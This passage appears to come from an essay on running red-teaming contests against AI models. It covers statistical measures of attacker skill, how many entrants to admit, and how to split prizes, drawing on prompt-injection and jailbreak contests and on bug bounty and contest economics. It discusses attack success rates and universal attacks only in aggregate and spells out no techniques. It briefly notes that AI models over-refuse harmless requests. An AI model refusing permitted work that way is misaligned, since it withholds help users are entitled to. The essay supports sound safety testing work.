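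log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a is the attacker's skill and d is the difficulty of the cell. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Raising a by about 0.7 doubles an attacker's odds on every cell.

In the hypothetical example below, an average attacker has an 8.5% chance of success on an easy target and a 0.5% chance on a hard one, which are the highest and lowest success rates for any model in the injection contest. A skilled attacker has twice the odds on both targets but spends most of their time on the hard one.

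| Hypothetical attacker | Success on easy target | Success on hard target | Attempts spent on easy target | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 15.7% | 1.0% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Average | 8.5% | 0.5% | 80% | 6.9% |

The skilled attacker is better on each target but looks much worse overall. Fitting the model to enough attempts would recover the true difference, because both attackers tried both targets.

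For the spring 2025 contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, in which the attacker talks to the model. These rates must use a smaller base than all 1.8 million attempts, because only about 3.4% of those succeeded. Clovis Mint, an entrant, however, found indirect attacks much harder than direct ones. Perhaps mainly strong attackers persisted with indirect attacks, or perhaps Mint's experience was unusual. A statistical model with separate effects for attackers and targets could help distinguish these explanations.

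LMSYS (2024), a research group known for ranking chatbots, used a closely related model for a public jailbreaking game. It treated each round as a match between a player and a prompt paired with a language model, and scored players, prompts and language models with an extended version of Elo, the chess rating system.

Ganguli and colleagues published an analysis of attacker differences in 2022. Anthropic had assigned its workers to AI models at random, without telling them which model they faced. The researchers fitted a linear mixed model that predicted the result of each attack from the AI model's size and safety measures, the harmfulness of the worker's stated aim, and the platform that had supplied the worker. It also included a random intercept for each worker, which estimates how far that person's results sit above or below average after adjusting for the other factors. This method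 pulls the estimates for workers with few attacks towards the average, so a short lucky streak is less likely to be mistaken for skill.

Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. The main comparisons between AI models held up after adjusting for worker ability, as they should when workers are randomly assigned to models. The measure of ability was shaky, though, because it came from an automated harmfulness score, and human raters agreed only weakly on which attacks had succeeded. The paper also doesn't estimate how much of the variation in success came from workers, AI models and chance, which is what a contest organiser would most like to know. Other researchers could estimate this from the public dataset, which includes an anonymous identifier for each worker.

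A single number may be too simple a measure of an attacker's skill. Clovis Mint's general method worked on every model in one challenge except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. In the injection contest, the most successful strategies for tool use, coding and screen operation hardly overlapped. An organiser with enough data could estimate each attacker's skill separately for each kind of target.

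### Tests to build into a contest

Statistical adjustment works poorly when entrants choose targets that suit them. Random assignment removes this problem, and the injection contest used a partial form of it. Its website gave the models different random cover names for each entrant, sorted them by name and preselected the first, so the default starting model was effectively random. The organisers could use their existing data to compare entrants on their first attempts, before they switched models.

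Giving every attacker the same limit on attempts controls for differences in effort. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used such a limit with AI models as the attackers. Across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with up to 25 tries at each harmful request, average success rose with the attacker's general capability. Because tries were capped, longer hours can't explain this result. The study doesn't establish whether people differ in the same way.

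For human entrants, the budget of attempts must be large enough to show differences in skill. An entrant with 79 attempts and a true success rate of 3.2% will often score anywhere from 1% to 5% by chance. If an attacker has twice the average odds of success, each person would need roughly 400 attempts for the gap to reach twice its standard error. On easier targets, where the average attacker succeeds 30% of the time, about 70 attempts would be enough. Both figures assume independent attempts, but reworded versions of one idea are not independent, so more attempts are needed in practice. A qualifying round on easy targets is therefore practical, although skill there may not carry over to hard ones.

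Entrants with lasting skill should also do well in the next contest. Organisers should compare success rates on new targets, adjusted for difficulty, because someone with a lot of free time could find the most breaks in both contests through effort alone. A quicker test within one contest is to split the behaviours into two random halves and check whether the entrants who did well on one half also did well on the other.

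No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed the same contest entrants from one event to the next. Gray Swan would be well placed to do this because it has run several contests on one platform. According to Croft, the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners, so it presumably believes their results were not due to luck alone.

The closest evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game whose players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed eight months of the game's records from 2023 and 2024, covering 3,244 attackers. The game shows players the full text of every attack on their account. When an attack had beaten a player's own defence, the player used it on someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar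 texts that were circulating but had not reached the player.

Copied texts, meaning those a player had received before first using them, succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts the player was the first to use. Part of this gap exists because players mostly copied texts that had already worked. Still, a player could reach a high success rate without inventing anything.

The most active players also did most of the copying. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack on their own account if it had succeeded than if it had failed. For players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Total past experience added little once Chen and colleagues accounted for recent activity. In this game, at least, effort brought players better attacks, which would look like skill in a table of success rates.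 The effect may be weaker in contests, where entrants usually can't read each other's attacks so easily. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a player's success rate in one month predicted the next month's, but the game's public records would allow it.

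## Deciding how many attackers to admit, and which

Organisers can't reliably predict who will find the next important break, so they have good reason to admit many people, any of whom might have a rare method. However, in a rank-order contest, which pays by final position, each extra entrant also lowers everyone else's chance of a prize, and the others may work less. Economists have studied this trade-off mainly in contests for software and product ideas. In much of the older theory, small contests work better, and in some models the best number of contestants is just two.

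### Why more entrants can help

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argued that this advice does not carry over simply to contests that look for new solutions. In their model, an organiser offers a prize for the best solution, and the quality of each solution is the sum of three parts:

quality = expertise + return on effort + luck

The balance depends on the task. In an *expertise-based project*, such as adapting a known process to a new factory, luck plays no role and experts have a head start. In an *ideation project*, such as designing a logo, all entrants are equally able and none can predict the judge's taste. In a *trial-and-error project*, each entrant runs many experiments, sees the results and submits the best one. Red-teaming is closest to trial and error, since an attacker usually sees whether an attack worked before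 submitting it.

Suppose n equally able entrants compete for a prize A, and each trial costs an entrant c. The model has an equilibrium, a point at which nobody gains by changing their plans, where each entrant runs

m = A(n − 1) / (c n²)

trials. Each person does less as n grows, but the total, A(n − 1) / (c n), still rises. With a hypothetical prize of $40,000 and a cost of $1 per trial, two entrants would run 10,000 trials each, or 20,000 together. Ten entrants would run 3,600 each, or 36,000 together, and 464 entrants would run only 86 each but nearly 40,000 together.

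Terwiesch and Xu conclude that free entry is always best for trial-and-error and ideation projects if the organiser cares only about the best solution, and they advise against charging an entry fee. In expertise-based projects, effort falls faster as rivals join, so free entry is better only if the benefit of finding a stronger expert outweighs the lost effort. An organiser who cares about the average solution should restrict entry in all three types of project.

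In this example, going from 10 entrants to 464 adds only 11% to the number of trials, so an organiser with any real cost per entrant might stop at a few dozen. But the calculation assumes that all entrants are equally able, so it leaves out the main reason for wanting a crowd in red-teaming, which is that a few people may have methods nobody else would find.

The model also predicts turnout poorly. In the model, people enter only if their expected profit covers the fixed cost of taking part. With the same prize and a fixed cost of $100 for signing up and learning the task, at most 20 people would enter. The indirect prompt injection contest offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464. People evidently enter for other reasons too, such as reputation or enjoyment, so poor odds alone won't keep turnout low.

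A more serious objection is that the effect of extra entrants depends on how often extreme luck occurs, as Ryvkin and Drugov (2019) show in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*. A little more effort changes the result only for someone who is almost level with the luckiest rival. If luck has a heavy tail, the luckiest of many rivals is usually far ahead, so extra effort rarely matters and total effort can fall as the field grows. Terwiesch and Xu assume a thin-tailed distribution, for which total effort rises as the field grows.

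In Ryvkin and Drugov's model, doubling a large field would cut total effort by about 35% if luck followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.63, the figure for finds in bug bounties, and the cost of effort rose with the square of effort. The luckiest draw would become about 1.5 times as large. An organiser looking for one exceptional break might accept that trade-off, but one who needs steady work across many cells probably shouldn't.

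### Predictable and uncertain problems

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the trade-off with records from TopCoder, a programming contest platform. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs. TopCoder divided the hundreds of competitors at each event into virtual rooms of at most 20, and they competed for rank within their own room. Some rooms had fewer people because the total didn't divide evenly or some registrants didn't show up.

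This gave the researchers 9,661 small contests, each with one room working on one problem. They compared rooms that faced the same problem and adjusted for competitors' skill. Each extra competitor lowered the average score, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The researchers then separated predictable problems from uncertain ones. TopCoder classified its problems under 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting. Problems from a single area usually had a standard solution. One, about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table, drew 264 submissions, and 82% were correct. Problems that combined several areas left competitors unsure how to begin. One, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

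| Effect of one extra competitor | Single-area problems | Multi-area problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

Extra competitors therefore reduced the best score on predictable problems and raised it on uncertain ones. The gain on uncertain problems was small, at 2.2 points per extra competitor. Going from 15 people to 20 would add about 11 points to a typical best score of 314. The gain may also be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.9 points, calculated from the published standard errors by treating the two types of problem as separate samples. The study more firmly supports a weaker claim, that extra competitors reduce the best score less when the problem is uncertain.

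### Which competitors respond to rivals

These averages combine people who may react to competition in opposite ways. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examines how reactions varied with skill among 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random and rated their skill from past results, so the researchers could compare equally skilled people in rooms of different sizes.

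They expected three different responses, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose only first place pays and the most skilled person always wins. Someone who is better than a fraction F of the pool then beats n − 1 rivals with probability F^(n−1). Now let a room grow from 17 people to 19:

- A person of median skill had practically no chance before and has none now, so there is no reason to change anything.
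- A person better than 90% of the pool sees their chance fall from 18.5% to 15.0%. They have lost almost a fifth of the expected reward for their work, so they ease off.
- A person better than 99% of the pool still has an 83% chance, down from 85%. They have a lot to protect, and the strongest of 18 rivals is likely to be a little better than the strongest of 16, so they work harder to stay ahead.

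The most skilled competitors scored higher in rooms of 19 people than in rooms of 17, those in the middle scored lower, and the weakest competitors' scores hardly changed. Only about 5% of the observations came from competitors skilled enough to score higher with more rivals.

Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the theoretical model to the data and simulated other designs. Enlarging the rooms from 14 people to 25 lowered the mean score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386. Larger rooms also save money, because each room has its own prizes. They put the saving at 56%, but sharing each set of prizes among 25 people instead of 14 cuts spending per person by 44%. Spending the saving on larger prizes raised the mean score by 113 points and the top score by 1,096.

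These gains at the top look surprisingly large compared with the 2011 results, in which the best score in a room barely changed. One likely reason is that the simulated top score belongs to someone at the very top of the skill range, and many real rooms had nobody that skilled. If the people who respond well to rivals make up 5% of the field, more than a third of 20-person rooms would contain none of them. The simulation also goes beyond the data, since no room in the sample had more than 20 people.

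In simulations, splitting the field into four equal skill divisions raised scores by about 1,500 points for the best people in the top division and by 268 for the best in the bottom one. People near the bottom of each division did worse because they no longer had weaker rivals to stay ahead of.

Boudreau and colleagues see little downside to open entry on TopCoder, but this conclusion depends on two safeguards. TopCoder caps room size, which limits the number of rivals anyone faces, and its upper division keeps weak newcomers away from the strongest competitors. A red-teaming contest with one leaderboard for everybody has neither safeguard.

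### What bug bounties add

A software bug bounty resembles a red-teaming contest because outsiders spend weeks looking for faults in a working system. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied the reward records of 35 public HackerOne programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2018). The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This suggests that a crowd doesn't run out of bugs to find as it grows.

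Recruiting more people may not have the same effect, for two reasons. First, a large programme with generous rewards and a lot of faulty code will attract more researchers and also yield more bugs per person, even if researchers don't affect one another. Second, the records list rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing, and many of the people an organiser recruits will be in that group.

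In a single programme, the number of bugs found per researcher followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.63. With such a tail, the largest number found by any one person grows roughly as the number of researchers to the power 1/1.63. Doubling the number of entrants therefore multiplies the expected top count by about 1.5, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about four. The top finder's share of the total falls by only about a quarter when the field doubles, so broad recruitment is a slow way to reduce a contest's dependence on one person. These estimates count bugs regardless of severity, so the top finder may not have found the most dangerous one.

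This growth must stop at an upper cut-off, which the paper gives as about 40 finds in the main text but about 400 in a figure caption. If the power law holds from one find upwards, about one researcher in 400 would exceed 40 finds. With a cut-off of 40, extra recruits beyond a few hundred successful researchers would therefore hardly improve the best individual result. With a cut-off of 400, the best result would keep growing until the programme had about 17,000 researchers.

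Discovery also slows with time. After launch, the typical weekly number of finds fell as time to the power −0.4, so week ten brought about 40% as many as week one. New programmes also drew researchers away. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Maillart and colleagues calculate that a researcher's expected payoff from the next bug keeps falling within one programme but rises slightly across all of them, so it makes sense for researchers to switch. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping past performers, and to publicise major software updates as fresh targets.

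### Whether attackers would behave like programmers

No red-teaming contest appears to have varied the number of entrants at random, so organisers have to judge how far the software results apply. The most obvious difference is scale, since adding two rivals noticeably changes a good programmer's odds in a room of 17 but hardly at all in a field of 464. Discouragement in a large contest probably comes from seeing on the leaderboard that the leaders are out of reach, and the TopCoder studies don't show how strong that effect is.

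The programmers also had a fixed 75 minutes, so they could vary only how hard they concentrated. An attacker who loses hope can leave on the first evening of a three-week contest, so discouragement may harm the contest more. How much rivals discourage an attacker depends on how the contest divides its money, since an attacker who earns a set sum for each break loses nothing when rivals join.

The distinction between predictable and uncertain problems probably applies to red-teaming too. If well-known tricks break a model, it resembles a single-area problem, and a few competent people will break it as thoroughly as a crowd. A model that resists those tricks is more like the basketball problem, for which nobody knows the right approach. This would justify a small panel for weak models and wide entry for robust ones. But competitors in the TopCoder study knew that every problem had a solution,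 whereas an attacker facing a very robust model doesn't know whether any attack will work and may give up sooner.

In a bug bounty, software companies repair the bugs, and the second person to report the same bug usually earns nothing, so easy finds become scarcer. In a red-teaming contest, the models normally stay unchanged until the end, and an attacker can try a successful method on the next cell. This may be why breaks in the injection contest kept arriving at a steady rate per attempt while finds on HackerOne declined week by week. The two measures also differ, because a weekly count falls when researchers leave, even if those who remain are just as successful.

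In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between the number of people who attacked a model and its attack success rate. This evidence is direct but weak, because most models attracted similar numbers of attackers. Success rate is also the wrong outcome for this question, since extra entrants could find new attacks while leaving the rate unchanged or even lowering it.

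A platform with regular contests could properly test the effect of leaderboard size. It could randomly assign entrants to leaderboards of 20 or 200 people, keep the prize money per person equal, and compare how many distinct cells the same number of entrants break in each group.

### The chance of including a rare expert

For an organiser who wants to find the worst break, the size of the field matters mainly because of rare experts. If a share p of potential entrants could find a universal attack, the chance that a random group of n includes at least one of them is

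1 − (1 − p)^n

In the injection contest, four of the 464 entrants each supplied a group of universal attacks alone. If this reflects the wider population, the share of such people, p, is 0.86%. A contest then needs about 350 entrants for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and about 80 for an even chance. A group of 183, the size of Anthropic's first invited panel, would include none about one time in five if its members were no better than the injection contest's entrants.

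Four people are a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the share is wide, from about 0.24% to 2.2%. The table shows how much the answer changes across that range. The last row is hypothetical and assumes the organiser can screen applicants well enough to raise the share to one in ten.

| Share of entrants able to find a universal attack | Entrants for a 50% chance of including one | Entrants for a 95% chance |
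|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | about 290 | about 1,250 |
| 0.86% (4 in 464) | about 80 | about 350 |
| 2.2% | about 30 | about 135 |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 7 | 29 |

The estimate of p may also be too low. The fifth group of universal attacks came from nine people, and counting them would raise the share to as much as 2.8%. The true share would be higher if grouping attacks by wording missed people who reworded a general method each time.

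Such a person may also fail to find the attack before the deadline. If each such person has only a 50% chance of success, the organiser needs about 690 entrants for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The share from the injection contest counts only the four who succeeded, so it already allows for such failures in a contest of similar length and difficulty. A harder target or a shorter contest would require more entrants.

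The formula also treats new entrants as random draws from the same population. Keen and skilled people probably hear about a contest first, so an organiser who extends recruitment from 200 people to 400 may find the second 200 weaker. The figure of 350 would then be too low. Recruiting from a different community may work better than advertising again to the same one, since it could bring methods that the first group lacks.

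### What an extra entrant costs

A contest's running costs depend much more on the number of attempts and breaks than on the number of people. Suppose each attempt costs the organiser ten cents in computing and each accepted break takes $5 of staff time to check. If the same 50 people led the injection contest in both attempts and breaks, each would have cost about $1,240, compared with $20 for each of the other 414. The whole contest would have cost about $70,000 to run, excluding prizes and setup, and the 414 would account for only 12% of that.

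Excluding ordinary entrants would therefore save little, even if the organiser could identify them beforehand. Limiting attempts or banning near-copies would do more to control costs. Reviewers could still fall behind in the first days, when a new contest attracts the most activity. Maillart and colleagues report that bug bounty programmes sometimes receive more submissions than they can handle, and suggest that managers could lower rewards while they catch up.

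Some costs do rise with each person admitted. If the models are unreleased or the target behaviours are dangerous, the organiser has to check identities, arrange non-disclosure agreements and control access. At a hypothetical $200 per person, vetting 350 people would cost $70,000, as much as running the whole contest in the example above. Each extra person is also another possible source of leaks, which are harder to put a dollar figure on. Long applications take entrants time and effort, and Terwiesch and Xu's model predicts that such a fixed cost of entry reduces participation. They suggest that organisers who benefit from free entry may want to pay part of that cost.

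### Open entry, invitation or a qualifier

Open entry suits publicly available models and harmless targets, where admitting another person costs almost nothing. It gives the organiser the best chance of including unknown talent without having to decide in advance what talent looks like. To keep mid-ranked competitors from getting discouraged, the organiser can copy TopCoder's rooms, giving small groups their own leaderboards. The method of grouping matters, since TopCoder's members disliked its early attempt at ranking competitors by skill and filling the rooms in that order. From 2004, it assigned people at random within each division.

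Inviting attackers makes sense when vetting is expensive, but only if the organizers can pick out the experts. For 30 invited people to give the same 95% chance of including an expert as 350 random ones, the share of experts among them must be more than ten times as high. No published contest shows that any screening method achieves this. Experience is an especially doubtful criterion, since relative newcomers took most of the top places in one security contest.

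Maillart and colleagues also argue against relying on a chosen few because each researcher has a mix of skills that uncovers bugs others miss, so a private programme loses useful skills when it shrinks the pool. Their evidence is that people rarely find many bugs in the same programme. Red-teaming seems to differ in this respect, since four people in the injection contest found broadly applicable attacks. But each found a different attack, so inviting only one of them would have missed the other three attacks.

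Organisers can try to combine the advantages of open and selective entry by holding an open qualifier, then a final for selected attackers. In autumn 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a virtual contest open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose attackers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security.

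The targets in the final were quite different. Attackers tested office software from four companies for six categories of risk, and someone who is good at extracting film spoilers may or may not be good at this. Kennedy and colleagues value the range of backgrounds in the resulting team, but they don't compare the finalists with people who failed to qualify, so we can't tell how much the qualifier improved the team's skill.

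A mediocre qualifier is good enough for an organiser who wants a single universal attack. Suppose that four of 464 entrants could find one and that 30 people reach the final. If the finalists were chosen at random, at least one of the four would get through only 24% of the time. If each of the four had a 50% chance of qualifying, at least one would get through 94% of the time. But on average that qualifier would also eliminate two of the four and their attacks, which is a serious loss for an organiser who wants coverage. That organiser should keep the breaks found in the qualifier and let eliminated entrants continue on the public models.

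When the real target is sensitive, the qualifier lets everyone take part on public models, so only the finalists need vetting. At the hypothetical $200 per person, vetting 30 finalists would cost $6,000, compared with about $93,000 for all 464 entrants.

Economic theory doesn't show that a qualifier followed by a smaller final is best in general. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied two-stage elimination contests in 2006, both for organisers who want the most total effort and for those who want the highest single effort. According to Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, Moldovanu and Sela's results imply that when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, the best structure depends on exactly how hard the effort is and how ability is distributed. Effort probably gets harder in this way in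 red-teaming, since the tenth hour of a day's work is harder than the first. The 2015 simulations of divisions suggest another risk. People who only just qualify are strong in the large field but weakest in the small one, and may do less in the final than they did in the qualifier.

An ongoing series can also serve as a qualifier. Gray Swan's weekly *Proving Ground* releases four new behaviours every Wednesday, so an organiser can see how the same people do on new targets over several months. Gray Swan awards ten points for each break and gives recognition for speed and regular participation, so a high total may reflect free time as much as skill. The series allows only one registration per person. Any qualifier needs this rule, because a second account would give someone a second chance to qualify.

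Whatever the criterion, an organiser could reserve a few of the 30 places for people drawn at random from those who failed to qualify. If these entrants did about as well as the other finalists, the qualifier would be selecting on something that doesn't matter in the final, and the organiser could change it before the next contest.

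## Setting the prizes

Prize rules affect how entrants spend their time. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and proposed a ratio of three to one. His answer is hard to judge because he never said what the organiser was trying to achieve. The best split for a red-teaming contest also depends on the organiser's goal, because the split that gets the most work from entrants may be a poor way to find one severe break or to spread attackers over many cells.

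### One prize or several

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2000; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001), Moldovanu and Sela took up Galton's question, looking for the allocation that produces the largest total effort. In their model, entrants differ in ability, each knows only their own, and everyone bears the cost of their effort whether they win or lose. Luck plays no part, so whoever puts in the most effort comes first, and in equilibrium this is always the ablest entrant.

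If each extra hour of work burdens an entrant no more than the last, all the money should go into a single prize, however ability varies across the field. If each extra hour is more of a burden than the last (economists call this convex costs), two or more prizes may work better.

Moving money from first to second prize makes weaker entrants work harder, because they are more likely to come second than first. The strongest entrants work less, because they have less to gain from winning. If each extra unit of effort is equally hard, the effort lost from the strongest entrants always outweighs the effort gained from weaker ones. This can reverse if each extra unit is harder than the last, because a small reward then gets a lot of extra work out of people who were barely trying.

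Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three entrants, in which the cost of effort rises with its square and the least able pay twice as much as the ablest for the same effort. The best split is about 63% for first prize and 37% for second. Their formulas also show who works more and who works less:

| Entrant | Effort with one prize | Effort with a 63/37 split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablest possible | 1.24 | 0.93 | −25% |
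| Median | 0.55 | 0.63 | +14% |
| Weaker than 80% of the pool | 0.21 | 0.39 | +87% |

Despite these large shifts, total effort rises by only about 4%. If costs were constant, the same split would reduce total effort by about 11%, so an organiser who misjudges the costs can lose more effort than a correct guess would have gained.

Attackers tire, so their cost of effort is probably convex, meaning that each extra hour is harder than the last. *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, which builds on Moldovanu and Sela's work, finds that when costs are convex and the first bit of effort is almost painless, the organiser should award a prize to nearly everyone. Moldovanu and Sela give a simpler example, in which the economist Avinash Dixit offered $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. Moldovanu and Sela tried the clapping themselves, reported that the pain rises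 steeply with time, and recommended offering several prizes.

### Light and heavy tails in luck

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, made the opposite simplification. Their entrants are equally able and, in equilibrium, work equally hard, so luck alone determines the ranking. The organiser again wants to maximise total effort.

A little extra work wins an entrant more prize money only if it moves them past someone else, so incentives depend on how close results are at each rank. If luck has a light tail, as in a bell curve, the top few results are fairly close, so a little extra work can decide who comes first, and a single prize gives the strongest incentive. If luck has a heavy tail, the luckiest entrant is usually too far ahead to catch, but results are closer together lower down, so the organiser should award prizes to many ranks.

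The best prize scheme depends on the *failure rate*, f(x) / (1 − F(x)), where f is the density of luck and F(x) is the share of draws below x. It measures how concentrated draws are at x, among those that reach at least x. If the failure rate rises throughout, winner-take-all is best. If it falls throughout, as in a pure power law, the best scheme pays equal prizes to everyone except the person in last place. If it rises and then falls, the best number of winners can lie in between, and it tends to grow with the number of contestants.

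Nine equal prizes give each of ten entrants five times the marginal incentive of a single prize when the distribution is a power law with a tail exponent of 1. Drugov and Ryvkin find that the best number of winners out of ten is three under one less extreme distribution and four or five under another.

Organisers should not copy the extreme case of paying everyone except the last-placed entrant, because the model assumes a fixed number of entrants. In an open contest, those prizes would attract hundreds of people who register only to collect a prize without doing any work.

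Both of these papers measure success by total effort. Körpeoğlu (2015), in *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, considers an organiser who cares only about the best K results. Winner-take-all is still optimal for any K under a broad class of luck distributions, but it may not be when entrants run a serious risk that subjective judges will dislike their work. Körpeoğlu also finds that the advantage of ideal contracts that pay for absolute performance over paying by rank grows as K rises and as results become less certain. An organiser who wants coverage needs many results and can't predict them, which is a reason to pay for breaks instead of rank.

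### A heavy tail in skill is a different thing

In the indirect prompt injection contest, the top 50 entrants found 88% of the breaks. This apparent heavy tail does not by itself show that organisers should share prizes widely, because Drugov and Ryvkin's theorem is about a heavy tail in luck, the part of a result that nobody controls or can foresee. Counts of breaks also depend on skill and hours worked.

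Drugov and Ryvkin's assumptions fit a contest where one entrant finds 87% of the breaks but nobody can predict who it will be. Every entrant starts with the same chance of finding that many, extra work hardly changes who does, and prizes for lower ranks give people a reason to work. The assumptions don't fit a contest where the same person finds 87% every time.

In Ada's contest, everyone else soon learns that first prize is out of reach. Lower prizes may keep them trying, but whether this raises total effort depends on how quickly extra effort gets harder. If each additional unit of effort is as hard as the last, a single prize is best in Moldovanu and Sela's model for any spread of ability. If each unit is harder than the last (convex costs), Drugov and Ryvkin point out that there is no obvious link between the spread of ability and the best number of prizes.

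Moderate sharing seems the safer choice until an organiser has tested whether the leaders' success persists. In the examples above, sharing changes total effort by 4% in one direction or 11% in the other when ability decides the ranking, but it can multiply the incentive when heavy-tailed luck decides it.

### Prizes and where entrants look

An organiser who wants coverage also cares about where entrants look, since a thousand hours spent on one easy cell reveal at most one broken cell. *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces* (Erat and Krishnan, 2012) models contests in which each outside searcher picks one approach to an open-ended problem. In the model, searchers cluster in the same regions, and the breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 searchers to 1,000 would widen it no more than going from 10 to 100. Recruiting more entrants is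 therefore a slow way to reach neglected cells.

In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler show how a prize rule can cause this clustering. Two firms each choose an approach, represented by a point on a line from 0 to 1. The ideal point is unknown, and the firm closer to it makes the better product. With a single fixed prize, both firms choose the middle, so the buyer gets the same approach twice. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and one firm sits at 0.5 and the other at 0.3. The firm at 0.5 is closer whenever the ideal is above 0.4, so it wins 60% of the time, and the firm at 0.3 can improve its chances by moving towards the middle.

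Their remedy is a *bonus tournament*, in which each firm can ask for either a low price or a high one. When its rival asks the low price, a firm can get the high price only if its product is better by at least the difference in price. Two firms with the same approach never have such a lead, so they have a reason to choose different approaches.

The nearest equivalent in red-teaming is a payment for breaking something that nobody else has broken. The analogy is loose, because the model has one buyer who chooses one product, and the firms can't vary how hard they work. It still suggests that prizes based only on rank will leave many entrants working on the same popular trick.

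### How the spring 2025 contest divided $171,800

The spring 2025 contest on AI agents combined nearly every kind of prize. Gray Swan published the full breakdown:

| Prize | Amount | Share | How entrants earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by number of cells broken | $86,000 | 50% | Top 40 in each of waves 1 and 2, top 60 in wave 3, top 100 overall |
| Pro-rata pools | $45,000 | 26% | Equal payment for each accepted break |
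| First-break bounties | $25,800 | 15% | $300 for the first to break one model on every behaviour in a wave |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | 6% | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | 3% | $100 each for the first 50 new users with a break |

The overall ranking split $45,000 among the top 100, with $2,000 for the winner and $500 each for places six to ten. This flat prize structure is much closer to Drugov and Ryvkin's shared prizes than to winner-take-all.

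Five entrants tied for first place with 924 breaks each. The contest nominally had 968 model-behaviour pairs, but 924 is exactly 21 models times 44 behaviours, so probably only 924 pairs counted, perhaps because two models joined late. If so, all five entrants broke every pair that counted, and speed alone decided who won $2,000 rather than $1,000.

Waves 1 and 2 shared a *pro-rata pool* of $15,000, and waves 3 and 4 had $15,000 each. Gray Swan gave the example of 3,000 breaks earning $5 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, which again put slow entrants at a disadvantage. If this limit applied to each pool separately, a paid break was worth at least $1, and at least 17,000 of the roughly 62,000 breaks earned nothing from the pools.

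A *first-break bounty* pays the first entrant to break a given cell or set of cells. The bounty was $300 for every model, although attack success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The only entrant to break the hardest cell of a wave got no bounty unless they were also first to finish the rest, so the bounties rewarded fast, thorough work more than difficult breaks.

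Paying for over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, makes sense because a model that refuses everything would resist every attack and be useless. The $100 newcomer prize was also well judged. Gray Swan paid out only when someone's total reached $100 and carried smaller sums over to later contests, so the prize let a beginner with one break get paid straight away.

Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8% of the nearly 2,000 participants. The top ten received about $53,700 between them, 31% of the total. Clovis Mint, who came fourth, earned the most at $9,262, while the winner earned $7,332. Only $2,000 of the winner's earnings, or 27%, came from overall rank, so weekly rankings, pools and bounties mattered more than final position.

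The contest produced 62,000 breaks over 968 cells, an average of about 64 per cell. The repeats are useful for comparing models and studying attacks, but only the first break in each cell added to coverage by cell, so an organiser interested only in coverage would want far fewer. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that every model eventually broke on every behaviour, so no prize rule could have improved coverage by cell. The choice of prize rule matters more with robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which entrants in the injection contest failed to break on most behaviours.

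### A prize that rivals can take over

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried a different rule in a contest with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges. The shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and a rival could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. Successful entrants also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (short chunks of text) they used. The seven highest scorers won prizes ranging from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh.

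An ordinary first-break bounty gives entrants no reason to return to a cell after its first break. Under the stealing rule, they keep working on it. Nasr and colleagues say the length penalty encourages innovation. It probably does to some extent, but a shorter prompt isn't necessarily more harmful or original, and trimming an old attack earns the same $200 as inventing a new one.

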